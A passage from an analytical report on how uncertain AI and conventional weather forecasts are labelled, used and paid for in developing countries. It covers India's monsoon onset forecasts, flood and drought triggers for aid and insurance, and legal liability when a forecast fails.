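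The best-known evidence on trust concerns published statistics, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague verbal statements rather than numerical ranges, which favours giving a range over a phrase such as "use with caution". However, the participants were judging figures such as unemployment or migration, and had nothing to lose if the figure was wrong.

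A closer parallel to a confidence label comes from medicine. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, showed about 2,100 Americans a graphic on whether eye protection prevents infection. Participants told that the evidence was low quality trusted it somewhat less than those told nothing about its quality, while those told it was high quality responded much like those told nothing. If forecasts work the same way, people treat an unlabelled forecast as a well-tested one, so omitting the label misleads them when the forecast is less reliable.

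Farmers act on forecasts. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes an experiment covering about 250 villages, in which researchers gave farmers a local forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. According to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, farmers in Telangana who learned that the season would be longer than they expected planted more land and tried new crops, while those who learned that it would be shorter planted less. These results show how farmers respond to what a forecast predicts, but none of the experiments tested what farmers do when a forecast is marked as coming from a model that nobody has checked in their district.

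### Choosing a monsoon forecast for 38 million farmers

The largest attempt to build local reliability into an AI forecast took place in India in 2025. Each week, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. A farmer who sows after the first rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so the forecasts defined onset as the first substantial five-day wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days.

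Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and ECMWF's physical model against readings from India's rain gauges. The monsoon begins only once a year, so to get more cases they also ran the open AI models on 1965–1978, before the period covered by the training data. In central India, most models' forecasts of the onset date one to 15 days ahead had errors about two days smaller than forecasts that used the historical average date. At longer lead times, most models were no better than the average. The ensembles were also generally overconfident, giving probabilities higher than the observed frequencies.

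The team chose ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with neural networks. Practical reasons mattered as much as accuracy:

- GraphCast lacked skill several weeks ahead.
- FuXi sometimes forecast no onset all summer.
- A longer-range version of FuXi could not be run in real time.
- GenCast took about 100 times as much computing as the others, so the team could not test it on enough years.

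The University of Chicago said in its announcement that the two chosen models consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models. But in the benchmark itself, Masiwal and colleagues find that no model was best across all regions and measures, and that the samples were too small for a definitive ranking. ECMWF's physical ensemble had a better Brier score than NeuralGCM over lead times of one to 30 days. Choosing the two models was defensible, but the evidence does not show that they were clearly better.

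### Comparing the forecast with what farmers already know

Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should go out only if it improves on what its users would otherwise believe. Some people adopt a forecast at face value, and a forecast worse than their own judgement harms them. The historical distribution of onset dates is too weak a reference for this purpose, because a farmer can see whether the rains have started. The researchers therefore updated it as the season went on:

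chance of onset next week, if none yet = historical chance of onset that week / historical chance of no onset so far

At one place in central India, the monsoon has started by 26 June in about 79% of years, and it starts in the following week in another 9%. If it hasn't started by 26 June, the chance that it starts in the next week is 0.09/0.21, or about 43%.

Neither AI model met this standard alone more than a week ahead. The researchers therefore combined them with the updated historical probabilities in a regression fitted to past seasons. The regression gave a predicted wet spell more weight on dates when the rains usually last, and its weights could differ for each week ahead. This in effect estimates w in the earlier formula from local data, so that the forecast relies more on history where the AI models are less skillful. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better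 than the updated history's. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but was still present four weeks ahead, and the blend's probabilities were well calibrated in both test periods.

The programme also withheld forecasts from some areas. Aitken and colleagues selected 32 grid cells, each two degrees (roughly 200 km) across, based partly on how well the AI models performed there. They avoided areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and areas where onset dates vary widely within a cell. Even in the selected cells, a probability that is well calibrated for the whole cell may not be calibrated for a single farm.

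### What the messages contained and what happened

Farmers received probabilities, not a single date or an instruction to plant. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that depends on its harvest but acceptable to one with a salary, and the ministry cannot know which families can accept that risk. Aitken and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are calibrated and farmers understand them, replacing them with a yes-or-no forecast cannot make a farmer better off on average.

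Precision Development (2025), the non-profit that designed the messages, tested several rounds of wording with farmers, although its account includes no sample message. According to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), the work included focus groups and trials of alternative versions, and sending the messages cost less than half a US cent per farmer. At that rate, the whole distribution cost less than $190,000.

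Some Indian agricultural scientists wanted forecast messages to contain different information. In *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, one argues that the messages should combine rainfall with soil moisture, heat stress and crop stage. That would make the forecast more useful for farming decisions, but each added variable would need its own check against local records.

In the unusual 2025 season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause from 20 May. The blended forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical distribution. Much of this advantage arose because the historical distribution was less accurate than usual, while the blend was about as accurate as in an ordinary season. All the cells also shared one monsoon, so the season was closer to a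 single test than to dozens of separate ones.

Some messages came too late. By the time distribution began, the monsoon had passed four of the 32 cells. In seven others, the rains that count as onset had arrived before the first message. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after onset. The ministry kept sending forecasts until India's weather service declared that the monsoon had reached at least half the cell, and that declaration uses a different definition of onset. Aitken and colleagues leave the late forecasts out of their scores because their lateness reflects distribution, not the model, though that distinction probably matters little to the farmers who received them.

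### Whether the forecasts helped

Higher income is a poor test of whether a forecast helped, as a worked example from Aitken and colleagues shows. A farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, or 81 and 16 with insurance. Droughts come in 10% of years. A forecast warns of drought in 20% of years, and drought follows half of the warnings. If the farmer buys insurance only after a warning, average income falls from 90 to 89.7. But a farmer who fears ruin is better off, because he now earns 16 in a drought instead of nothing.

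One proposal is to count the decisions that farmers change because of a forecast. This works only if the forecasts are calibrated and include what farmers already know, since a confident but wrong forecast also changes decisions.

In an earlier pilot in 2024, about 850,000 farmers in Telangana received a forecast, 40 days ahead, that gave a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon, and another 8.6 million received seasonal rainfall forecasts. Precision Development's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* reports that in a phone survey of 339 farmers, 89% wanted more forecasts and 90% found the information useful for planting decisions. A stated range evidently did not put them off, but these answers do not show whether they understood the forecast.

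A randomised trial in the state of Odisha examines understanding more directly. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the state randomly chose 57 of 117 administrative blocks to receive voice messages from 22 May 2025. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* lists how well farmers understand probabilities as one of its outcomes. Farmers in all 117 blocks also received the text messages, so the trial measures what the voice messages add, not the effect of receiving a forecast at all.

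### The 2026 season and other countries

India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026, as Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The service also issued a separate forecast for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of India. According to the Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026), the monsoon arrived about five days outside that forecast's four-day margin. One miss can't show that the margin was too narrow, because even a good 90% range misses one year in ten. But readers can't judge how often to expect a miss when a margin is published without a probability. The Kerala date is also only weakly correlated with onset elsewhere in India, so the miss is not evidence against the local forecasts.

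The OpenAI Foundation has since committed $60 million to expand AI forecasting to 100 million farmers in three years, with several of the same organisations involved (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). According to a World Bank report cited in Kulkarni's *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (2026), AI forecasts have saved farmers there up to $560, although this is the largest saving and not the typical one.

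India is an unusually favourable place for this method. The historical part of the blend draws on 124 years of rain-gauge data. Aitken and colleagues found that using fewer years barely reduced the blend's skill, and suggest that it could work where records are shorter, as in East Africa. But they shortened only the history of onset dates. The regression that combined this history with the AI models was still fitted to Indian gauge data for 2000–2024. A country without a comparable record could send similar text messages far more easily than it could reproduce the calibration behind them.

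### Do warnings make people ignore good forecasts?

Many forecasters worry that if they admit doubt, people will disregard a warning that could save them. The medical experiments give this worry some support, since a label of low quality reduced trust. Whether lower trust does harm depends on how reliable the forecast is. Suppose protecting a grain store costs 6 and a flood would cost 10, so protection is worthwhile when the chance of flooding exceeds 60%. The forecast gives an 80% chance.

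| True chance of flooding | Average cost if the owner believes the forecast | Average cost if the owner ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 8 |
| 40% | 6 | 4 |

A warning that makes the owner ignore the forecast leaves the owner 2 worse off in the first case and 2 better off in the second. A general caution on every forecast has both effects. A label helps only if it separates the places where the forecast works from the places where it doesn't, and Google's unverified category includes both.

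Expressing uncertainty in numbers may do little harm to trust. Numerical ranges barely affected it in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, and Indian farmers wanted to know the odds that a forecast would be right. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more profitable crops after the 2025 forecast and said afterwards that his trust had grown because it was accurate. Trust gained this way could fall after a wrong forecast, unless people knew the odds and expected some failures from the start.

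On this evidence, a forecaster with a local record should correct the probability and publish it without a vague caution. Without a record, the most useful label would explain the doubt and give the reader a way to reduce it, such as "no one has measured this river, so check the water level upstream before acting". A trial like Odisha's could cheaply test whether people beside an unmeasured river would respond better to that label than to "use with caution".

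## Using uncertain forecasts to release aid and insurance

Some aid agencies and insurers agree in advance to release money when a forecast reaches a set value, called a trigger. This saves time because no new decision is needed, but an error in the forecast can lead directly to an unneeded payment or a missed one.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a village costs 25 and would prevent a flood loss of 100. An agency that acts pays 25 whether or not the flood comes. An agency that waits has an expected loss of 100 times the probability of the flood. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

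p > C / L

Here p is the probability of the flood, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. In this case the agency should act when p is above 25%.

| Forecast | True frequency | Decision | Average cost | Average cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Act | 25 | 25 |
| 40% | 15% | Act | 25 | 15 |
| 15% | 40% | Wait | 40 | 25 |
| 90% | 40% | Act | 25 | 25 |

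In the second row, the agency spends 25 to avoid an expected loss of 15. In the third, it accepts an expected loss of 40 that it could have prevented by spending 25. The forecast in the last row is badly calibrated but does no harm, because 90% and 40% are both above the threshold. An agency therefore needs good calibration mainly around its threshold.

Real programmes depart from the simple rule in two ways. Some actions, such as clearing drains, are useful even if no flood comes. If that benefit is worth B, the threshold falls to (C − B)/L, so a benefit of 10 lowers it from 25% to 15%. An agency that can afford only one response will also have nothing left for a worse flood later if it acts now. If keeping the money is worth V, the threshold rises to (C + V)/L. If V is 35, the agency should wait until the chance of a flood reaches 60%.

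### A flood trigger in Uganda

In November 2015 the Red Cross handed out supplies in north-eastern Uganda because GloFAS, the European flood forecasting system, predicted high water. The area then flooded. PreventionWeb's *Uganda* describes this as the first time the Red Cross had acted before a disaster on a scientific flood forecast. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, 2016) matched each trigger in that pilot to the agency's willingness to act "in vain" and to how long the action would stay useful. Water purification tablets, for example, keep for weeks, but evacuated families soon want to go home.

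The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved a national protocol in 2021. IFRC's *Uganda* (2021) sets these conditions for releasing aid:

- GloFAS gives at least a 70% chance of a five-year flood in a high-priority district, or of a ten-year flood elsewhere.
- The flood would affect more than 1,000 households.
- The forecast comes five days ahead.
- The false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that no flood follows, is at most 0.5 at that location.

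Under the cost-loss rule, a false-alarm ratio of 0.5 is acceptable if acting avoids a loss at least twice the cost of acting. But if GloFAS were calibrated, floods would occur at least 70% of the time when it forecast a probability of 70% or more, so the false-alarm ratio would be at most 0.3. The protocol therefore allows for overconfident forecasts.

The evidence for the limit is thin. Analysts compared GloFAS with twelve river gauges and found a positive score on a measure of discrimination, the chance that the system gives a higher forecast on a flood day than on another day. Guessing scores 0.5. In the protocol, a score above 0.5 is wrongly taken to mean that hits outnumber false alarms. A system that raises an alarm on 8 of 10 flood days and on 99 of 990 other days would score 0.85, but about 93% of its alarms would be false.

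The test also used flows above the 90th percentile, which a river exceeds on about 36 days a year, because five-year floods are too rare to score forecasts on. Ficchì, of the University of Reading, describes how researchers estimated false-alarm ratios for the Uganda Red Cross from 21 years of past GloFAS forecasts. A river has about four five-year floods in that time. If a system had raised four alarms over those years and two were false, the true false-alarm ratio could be anywhere between about 7% and 93%.

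The trigger fired on 15 November 2023, during El Niño. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Final Report* (2024) gives the required probability as 60%, without explaining the change from 70%. The forecast identified 16 districts as at risk, and the Red Cross concentrated on three of them, Butaleja, Ntoroko and Kikuube. A flood reached Butaleja on the third day, but the other two districts did not flood during the operation. The forecast had counted 1,482 people at risk in Butaleja and 40,732 in the other two, so about 96% of the people it counted in the three districts were in places that did not flood during the operation.

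IFRC also lists "multiple false alarms" that season and floods that the forecasting portal missed, although one rainy season is not enough to establish a false-alarm ratio. The triggers required far more aid than the Red Cross could pay for. It gave shelter kits and water supplies to 350 households, compared with a target of 2,383. It also cleared drains and spread hygiene advice, which had some value even in the dry districts.

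### Cash before floods in Nigeria

In 2024, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's river forecasts to send people cash before floods in Kogi State, Nigeria. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) explains that a partner, JBA Global Resilience, turned the forecasts into maps of where water would spread. GiveDirectly paid when the map showed at least 20% of a community's area under water. GiveDirectly published no probability for this trigger, so outsiders can't compare it with a cost-loss ratio.

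About 3,250 people received $105 each between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. The forecast had come in time, but identity checks delayed payments to another 1,400 people, about 30% of the recipients, until 24 October, three days after the peak. Residents also reported water levels each day, which helped the charity catch early floods that the AI forecasts might have missed.

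All 53 communities flooded in 2024, but this is weak evidence for the trigger because GiveDirectly had chosen communities known to flood. The charity presents the result as confirmation of its targeting. If it had simply paid every community every year, all of its 2024 payments would still have gone to communities that flooded. Measuring false alarms would require data from communities or years without floods.

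The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria in 2022 to test whether early cash helps more than late cash. Half of the 1,450 households received cash before the flood peak and half afterwards. The organisation used local knowledge, river and weather data and satellite images to set its thresholds for releasing cash (International Rescue Committee, 2023). *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* reports that households paid early took more protective steps than those paid later but did not consume significantly more.

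The timing of the survey may explain part of the consumption result. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the later payment went out in early November, about two months late, and researchers surveyed households in December. The comparison group had therefore just received its money, and a survey in October, before that payment, could have produced a different result.

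### Malawi's drought insurance

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sells governments drought cover that pays according to a model instead of measured losses. The model, a non-AI system called Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to calculate whether a chosen crop got enough water, estimates how many vulnerable people any shortage affects, and converts that number into the cost of helping them.

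Malawi paid an insurance premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season. *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical review by Reeves (2017) for the charity ActionAid, gives the policy's terms. The policy would pay if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. By Reeves's calculation, the payment would be about 27% of any cost above that level, up to $30 million.

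In Malawi, the rains started late and long dry spells followed. According to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned, ARC's model put the number of people affected at 4 million in mid-season. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell to about 20,000, far too few for an insurance payout. Officials refused to sign the end-of-season report in April 2016 because it did not match the ruined crops they had seen. The president declared a state of emergency that month, and in May a national assessment backed by UN agencies found that 6.5 million people needed food aid.

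ARC commissioned Malawian researchers to investigate. They found that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in about 90 days, while the model assumed they grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days. The model calculated a recovery because late rain can still help slow-growing maize, but that rain comes too late for fast-growing maize that has already flowered in a dry spell.

With the crop corrected, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million. ARC's insurance company issued an amended policy, and African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 14 November. Malawi received the money in January 2017, nine months after declaring the emergency. It had planned on a payout in May so that food distribution could start by August. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

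How the parties reached that sum is disputed. In September, *Malawi to get K3 billion from insurer* in The Nation had quoted the finance minister as saying that African Risk Capacity (ARC) had agreed to pay about $4 million. Reeves takes this as a sign of bargaining. ARC replied that it had not negotiated, that its members approved the policy change unanimously, and that the corrected model triggered the payout under the contract. In both accounts, Malawi was not due a payout until the insurer agreed to change the policy. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing such decisions.

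The maize variety probably explains only part of the error. The e-Pact evaluators could not confirm that it was the full cause, because the Malawian survey found low yields in both fast- and slow-maturing varieties. An early ARC analysis also found that changing the variety raised the estimate, but not enough to trigger a payout. The model left out the season's unusual heat and the damage a dry spell does at flowering. Reeves adds that the model defined normal rainfall by the previous five seasons, most of them dry, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry.

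Even a perfect drought model would not have matched the national assessment. The assessment counted everyone short of food, including people still suffering from the previous year's floods or unable to afford higher prices, while the policy covered only the effects of that season's drought. This difference in scope doesn't justify an estimate as low as 20,594, but some of the remaining gap between 2 million and 6.5 million comes from it and not from model error.

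Global AI crop models are exposed to the same failure because they usually have no data on seed varieties. ARC had concentrated on matching past droughts, and a model trained on old harvests does much the same. The error would also be harder to correct in an AI model. Investigators in Malawi could find the growing period in the settings, change it and rerun the calculation, but a neural network trained on rainfall and yields may have no such setting.

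### False alarms and missed events

The aid programmes report little about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. IFRC records false alarms in Uganda but does not compare communities' responses before and after them. The best evidence comes from richer countries and other hazards. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

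*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads on the advice of a forecasting aid. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. Agencies may therefore gain more from publishing probabilities than from raising a trigger slightly to avoid criticism over false alarms.

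Neither study involved people who receive cash. A family that gets $105 before a flood that never comes has lost nothing and has little reason to distrust the next message, whereas a family that moved its animals or gave up a day's work has lost time or income. The effect of a false alarm on later behaviour probably depends on whether people received cash or had to act on the alert themselves. A trial could test this by following both groups through a second alert.

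Missed events are harder to count than false alarms. An agency reports on each activation but may not report on a flood that failed to trigger aid, so the published record will tend to include a larger share of the false alarms than of the misses. Misses are easier to identify in insurance because governments complain when a payout does not come.

*Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examined payouts from 2020 to 2023. The median drought payment arrived 116 days after the season ended, or 68 days when countries where the model disagreed with actual losses are excluded. African Risk Capacity (ARC) aims to pay in fewer than 30 days from the trigger. Disputes over the model and slow approval of spending plans caused the longest delays. ARC (2023) acknowledges that poor rainfall data in 2021 again led to large errors in the modelled impact.

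A late payment can do households much of the harm that a missed one would. In the same evaluation, Oxford Policy Management (2025) found that in three of four responses people were already eating less or selling land and other assets before aid arrived. Only one of five responses delivered aid earlier than usual, by a month.

These delays change the cost-loss calculation. ARC says early, planned help is more than four times as cost-effective as the usual appeals. If that means spending 25 avoids a loss of 100, spending is worthwhile when the chance of drought is above 25%. But if the money arrives in time only one time in five, the average loss avoided falls to 20, and spending 25 is not worthwhile even when the drought is certain. An agency with slow payment systems may gain more from fixing them than from a better forecast.

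### Who should carry the error

Basis risk is the mismatch between a model's result and real losses. Under a standard contract, the insured carries this risk. If the model misses a drought, the government has paid the premium but gets no payout. It has to find relief money elsewhere, and families go without food until it does. Malawi did not renew its policy the next season. When officials set the budget, they still did not know whether they would be paid for the previous season.

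Making the insurer pay for every missed drought would raise the premium, so the governments that buy the cover would still bear most of the cost of the model's errors. Suppose a policy pays $10 million, droughts come in 20% of years, and the model detects three quarters of them but also triggers a payout in 5% of the years without drought. The insurer then pays in 19% of years, so the cover costs at least $1.9 million a year. If the insurer also pays for the missed droughts but can't reclaim the mistaken payouts, it pays in 24% of years and the minimum cost rises to $2.4 million a year.

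The model's misses account for that extra $0.5 million a year, which a donor could pay into a separate fund. Donors already carry other parts of the risk. The IFRC's disaster fund paid for the actions in Uganda's dry districts, and the African Development Bank helped finance the insurance behind an $11.2 million drought payout to Malawi in 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. But this arrangement lasts only as long as the donor's interest. *Ex-post evaluation ARC Replica, Africa regional* (2023), a review by the German development bank KfW of similar policies held by aid agencies, concludes that they depend on continuous financing.

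Modellers usually bear none of the financial loss when their forecasts are wrong. Google supplies its flood forecasts free, and its charitable arm, Google.org, gave $4.6 million for the Nigerian cash programmes, according to International Rescue Committee (2024). Google.org therefore helps pay for false alarms there, but it loses no money when a forecast misses a flood. Charging modellers for errors would encourage them to improve calibration, but also to withdraw from the places with the fewest records.

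The fairest way to divide the cost of an error depends on who could have prevented it. ARC and Malawi agreed on the crop setting together, and the government had itself given free fast-maturing seed to about 1.8 million people. The e-Pact evaluators concluded that the two should share responsibility. Neither the government nor the insurer can remove, within a season, the errors that remain because a country has few gauges or harvest surveys, so a donor fund is the best way to cover the cost of those errors.

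Such a fund would need its own trigger. Reeves reports that Germany, which helped to finance ARC, opposed setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. A rule agreed beforehand would answer that concern. For example, the fund could pay a fixed advance whenever the national food assessment finds three times as many people in need as the model does. That rule would have released money to Malawi in May 2016, and the argument about maize could still have continued until November.

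## Legal liability for a failed forecast

When Malawi's drought insurance failed to pay, the government could dispute the contract. Someone who uses a free forecast usually has no contract with the provider, so any claim must rest on negligence law or rules on defective products.

Suppose a family in a low-income country lives beside a river without a gauge. In the rainy season, the daughter checks a free flood service run by a foreign AI company. The service shows a low risk for the week, so the family stays at home. Two nights later, the river floods the house and kills the father and the family's goats.

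### What the family would have to prove

A family harmed by a failed forecast could sue the company that produced it, an aid agency that passed it on, or the national weather service, which usually holds the official mandate to issue warnings. In common-law countries such as Kenya and India, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach. Many former French colonies in Africa inherited a civil-code rule that requires fault, damage, and a causal link, with no separate test of duty.

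A court in the family's own country could probably hear the case, because the harm happened there. But if the company has no assets in that country, the family would have to ask a court in, say, California to enforce the judgment. Suing in the United States is also difficult. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of claims over a plane crash in Scotland, partly because a foreign claimant's choice of an American court carries less weight than an American claimant's.

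The flood alone would not prove that the forecast was bad, since a flood should follow one in twenty well-calibrated forecasts of 5%. The family would need a series of forecasts. If floods followed 12 of 40 independent forecasts of 5%, when the expected number is two, the probability of at least that many floods would be less than one in a million if the forecasts were well calibrated. But nobody has measured this river, which makes the forecast doubtful and also leaves the family without the records that would be the best evidence against it.

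Proving a bias would still not establish fault. According to the lawyer and physicist Ronald Standler, cited in *Someone to Blame*, Klein's (2003) review of American lawsuits over weather forecasts, a claimant must show that the forecaster collected or analyzed data in a way that fell below the profession's minimum standard, for example by using instruments known to be defective or untested software with serious errors.

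The family must also show that a careful forecast would have saved them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a careful company would have warned them in time, and a 70% chance that they would have left after a warning. Each step meets the usual standard of proof in common-law civil cases, which is "more likely than not", but the chance of both is only 42% if they are independent. Courts rarely multiply such figures, but a defendant's lawyer might do so to dispute the claim.

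The company's best defense may be that the family would have stayed home even without a forecast. In that case, the service failed to help them but did not make them worse off. The family's claim is much stronger if they were about to leave and the forecast changed their minds.

### Why state forecasters rarely lose

The best-known American case began on 21 November 1980, when two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. The next day they met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. One boat sank, killing three men, and a fourth man was lost overboard from the other.

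In *Brown v. United States* (1984), the US District Court in Massachusetts found the government negligent. A weather buoy at the fishing grounds had been sending erratic wind readings since September, and the national forecasting centre had stopped passing them on to local offices. Two possible replacement buoys had drifted away. Klein puts the damages at $1.25 million.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment in *Brown v. United States* (1986). American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes its "discretionary functions", which include decisions on policy and on how to spend limited funds. The court held that weather forecasting was such a function, because otherwise a judge could find any forecast inadequate for lack of another buoy, a faster computer or more staff. It assumed for the sake of argument that failing to fix the buoy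 was unreasonable, and did not decide whether working wind sensors would have changed the forecast.

The judges had to distinguish the case from an earlier Supreme Court case about a lighthouse. The government had no duty to provide the lighthouse, but once it had listed the light as working and ships relied on it, it had to take care to keep the light on. The weather service had offered only a prediction and had not stated that the buoy was working. The court did not think sailors could rely on a prediction being of any particular quality.

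The families also argued that the service should have told sailors that the wind data were missing. The First Circuit rejected this too, because the government's policy of not reporting changes inside its forecasting system was discretionary. Under that reasoning, a US government forecaster has no enforceable duty to say where its observations are sparse. The reasoning would not cover a false statement that a particular instrument is working.

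Later decisions have followed *Brown*. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the same exception to weather forecasts, citing budgets and the dangers of warning too often. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* lists a 2001 ruling that protected the weather service after it issued no warning of rip currents. The family in the example could not bring such a claim anyway, because the main American statute excludes harm suffered in a foreign country.

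India's own government may have even clearer protection. The Disaster Management Act of 2005 bars suits against the central and state governments over work done in good faith under the Act (section 73). It also gives officials immunity from legal process over any disaster warning they issue in their official capacity (section 74). Section 74 less clearly covers a failure to warn, because it refers to warnings that officials issued, but the good-faith rule in section 73 may cover it.

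Article 37 of Brazil's 1988 constitution makes public bodies liable for damage their agents cause, even without proof of fault. However, Brazilian courts have often required proof of fault when the complaint is that the state failed to act, for example by not issuing a flood warning.

### Failed prediction and false reassurance at L'Aquila

On 31 March 2009, a group of experts met in the Italian city of L'Aquila to discuss a series of small tremors. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged seven of those at the meeting with causing death and injury by negligence, and the L'Aquila court convicted them all in 2012. According to IFLScience, the judge said he was punishing them for failing to investigate the risk thoroughly, not for failing to predict the earthquake.

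In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against the seventh defendant, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a former deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, but reduced his six-year sentence to a suspended two-year sentence, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also let De Bernardinis's conviction stand.

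De Bernardinis had told a television reporter that the tremors posed no danger. The court found evidence that some victims had meant to leave their homes but stayed because of what he said. Italian lawyers call it psychological causation when one person's words cause harm by changing another's decision. This is hard to prove. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the defence argued nobody had shown a clear causal link. Even the judge who convicted all seven did not find the link for every victim.

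L'Aquila was a criminal case under Italian law, so it would not bind a court hearing the family's civil claim, but it suggests what evidence would help them. The forecast would look like a cause of the death if neighbours could testify that the family always moved to higher ground after heavy rain, and that this time they stayed because of what they saw on the daughter's phone. However, a low-risk colour on a map is less reassuring than an official saying on television that there is no danger.

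### Free services and their disclaimers

A private company cannot claim the immunity of a state, but it may have other protection. In June 1997 Charles Cobb went boating in Florida after The Weather Channel had forecast no bad weather. A storm threw him from the boat and he drowned. His estate sued for $10 million in *Brandt v. The Weather Channel*. According to Klein, the court dismissed the case because forecasting is inexact, mass media owe no legal duty to the general public, liability could restrict free speech, and Cobb had no contract with the channel.

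A flood service forecasts for particular river points, and some services send alerts to the phones of people nearby, so the company has a much better idea than a television broadcaster of who might rely on its forecasts. That difference could affect liability, but no court decision in Klein's review addresses it.

Giving a forecast away does not by itself remove a duty of care, just as a lighthouse operator can owe a duty to ships that pay nothing to use the light. The lack of payment mainly removes a claim in contract, though some organisations may still have one. Google's *Flood forecasting resources* names two companies, Deltares and WNI, that make its model's outputs available to their clients. A client could write accuracy standards into its contract, but a family living downstream would not be a party to that contract.

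Google Research states on Flood Hub that flood conditions are "for informational purposes only" and tells users to check official sources. Yet Google also describes its tools as a way to give agencies and communities "life-saving information". A family suing over a failed forecast would cite that description, and Google would cite the notice on Flood Hub in its defense. The notice should be the strongest defense against an agency that employs its own hydrologists. It should be weaker against a family whose river has no official forecast, or who received the information from someone else and never saw the notice.

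Google offers its forecast data under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0 and its model code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences disclaim warranties and limit liability. An agency that builds an alert system on the data accepts those terms, but a family that relies on the alerts has not agreed to them.

A company whose own tests show that a model performs poorly on rivers without gauges can foresee harm from a failed forecast, which makes a failure to warn users harder to defend. Clearly disclosing the weakness can help the company's defence because it gives users less reason to rely on the forecast. A general caution shown for every river would not have that effect.

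The label "verified" might carry more legal risk than the forecast beside it. It describes a check that has already happened, not a prediction, so a false label would resemble the statement about the lighthouse. Google also verifies some sites by their similarity to a nearby river, so the label could be true by Google's definition and still mislead the family.

### European product liability

Under the European Union's (EU) new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person need not prove carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, and it covers free products if a business supplies them in the course of its commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December.

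If the same disaster struck a family in Romania, they would have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider how the company presented it and what its intended users need. If the product is meant to prevent damage, judges must also consider whether it failed to do so. This last factor seems to fit a flood warning service closely.

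The company could not use its terms to exclude liability to the family. A notice could still affect the result, because it is part of how the company presents the product and may lower the level of safety that users can expect.

The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include its test results for the region. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the family shows that they are likely but technical complexity still makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

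The company can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use if the company's own tests had found the weakness. If a dam operator also contributed to the flood, the company would still owe the family the full amount. The law covers the father's death and the damage to the house, but not animals kept exclusively for business.

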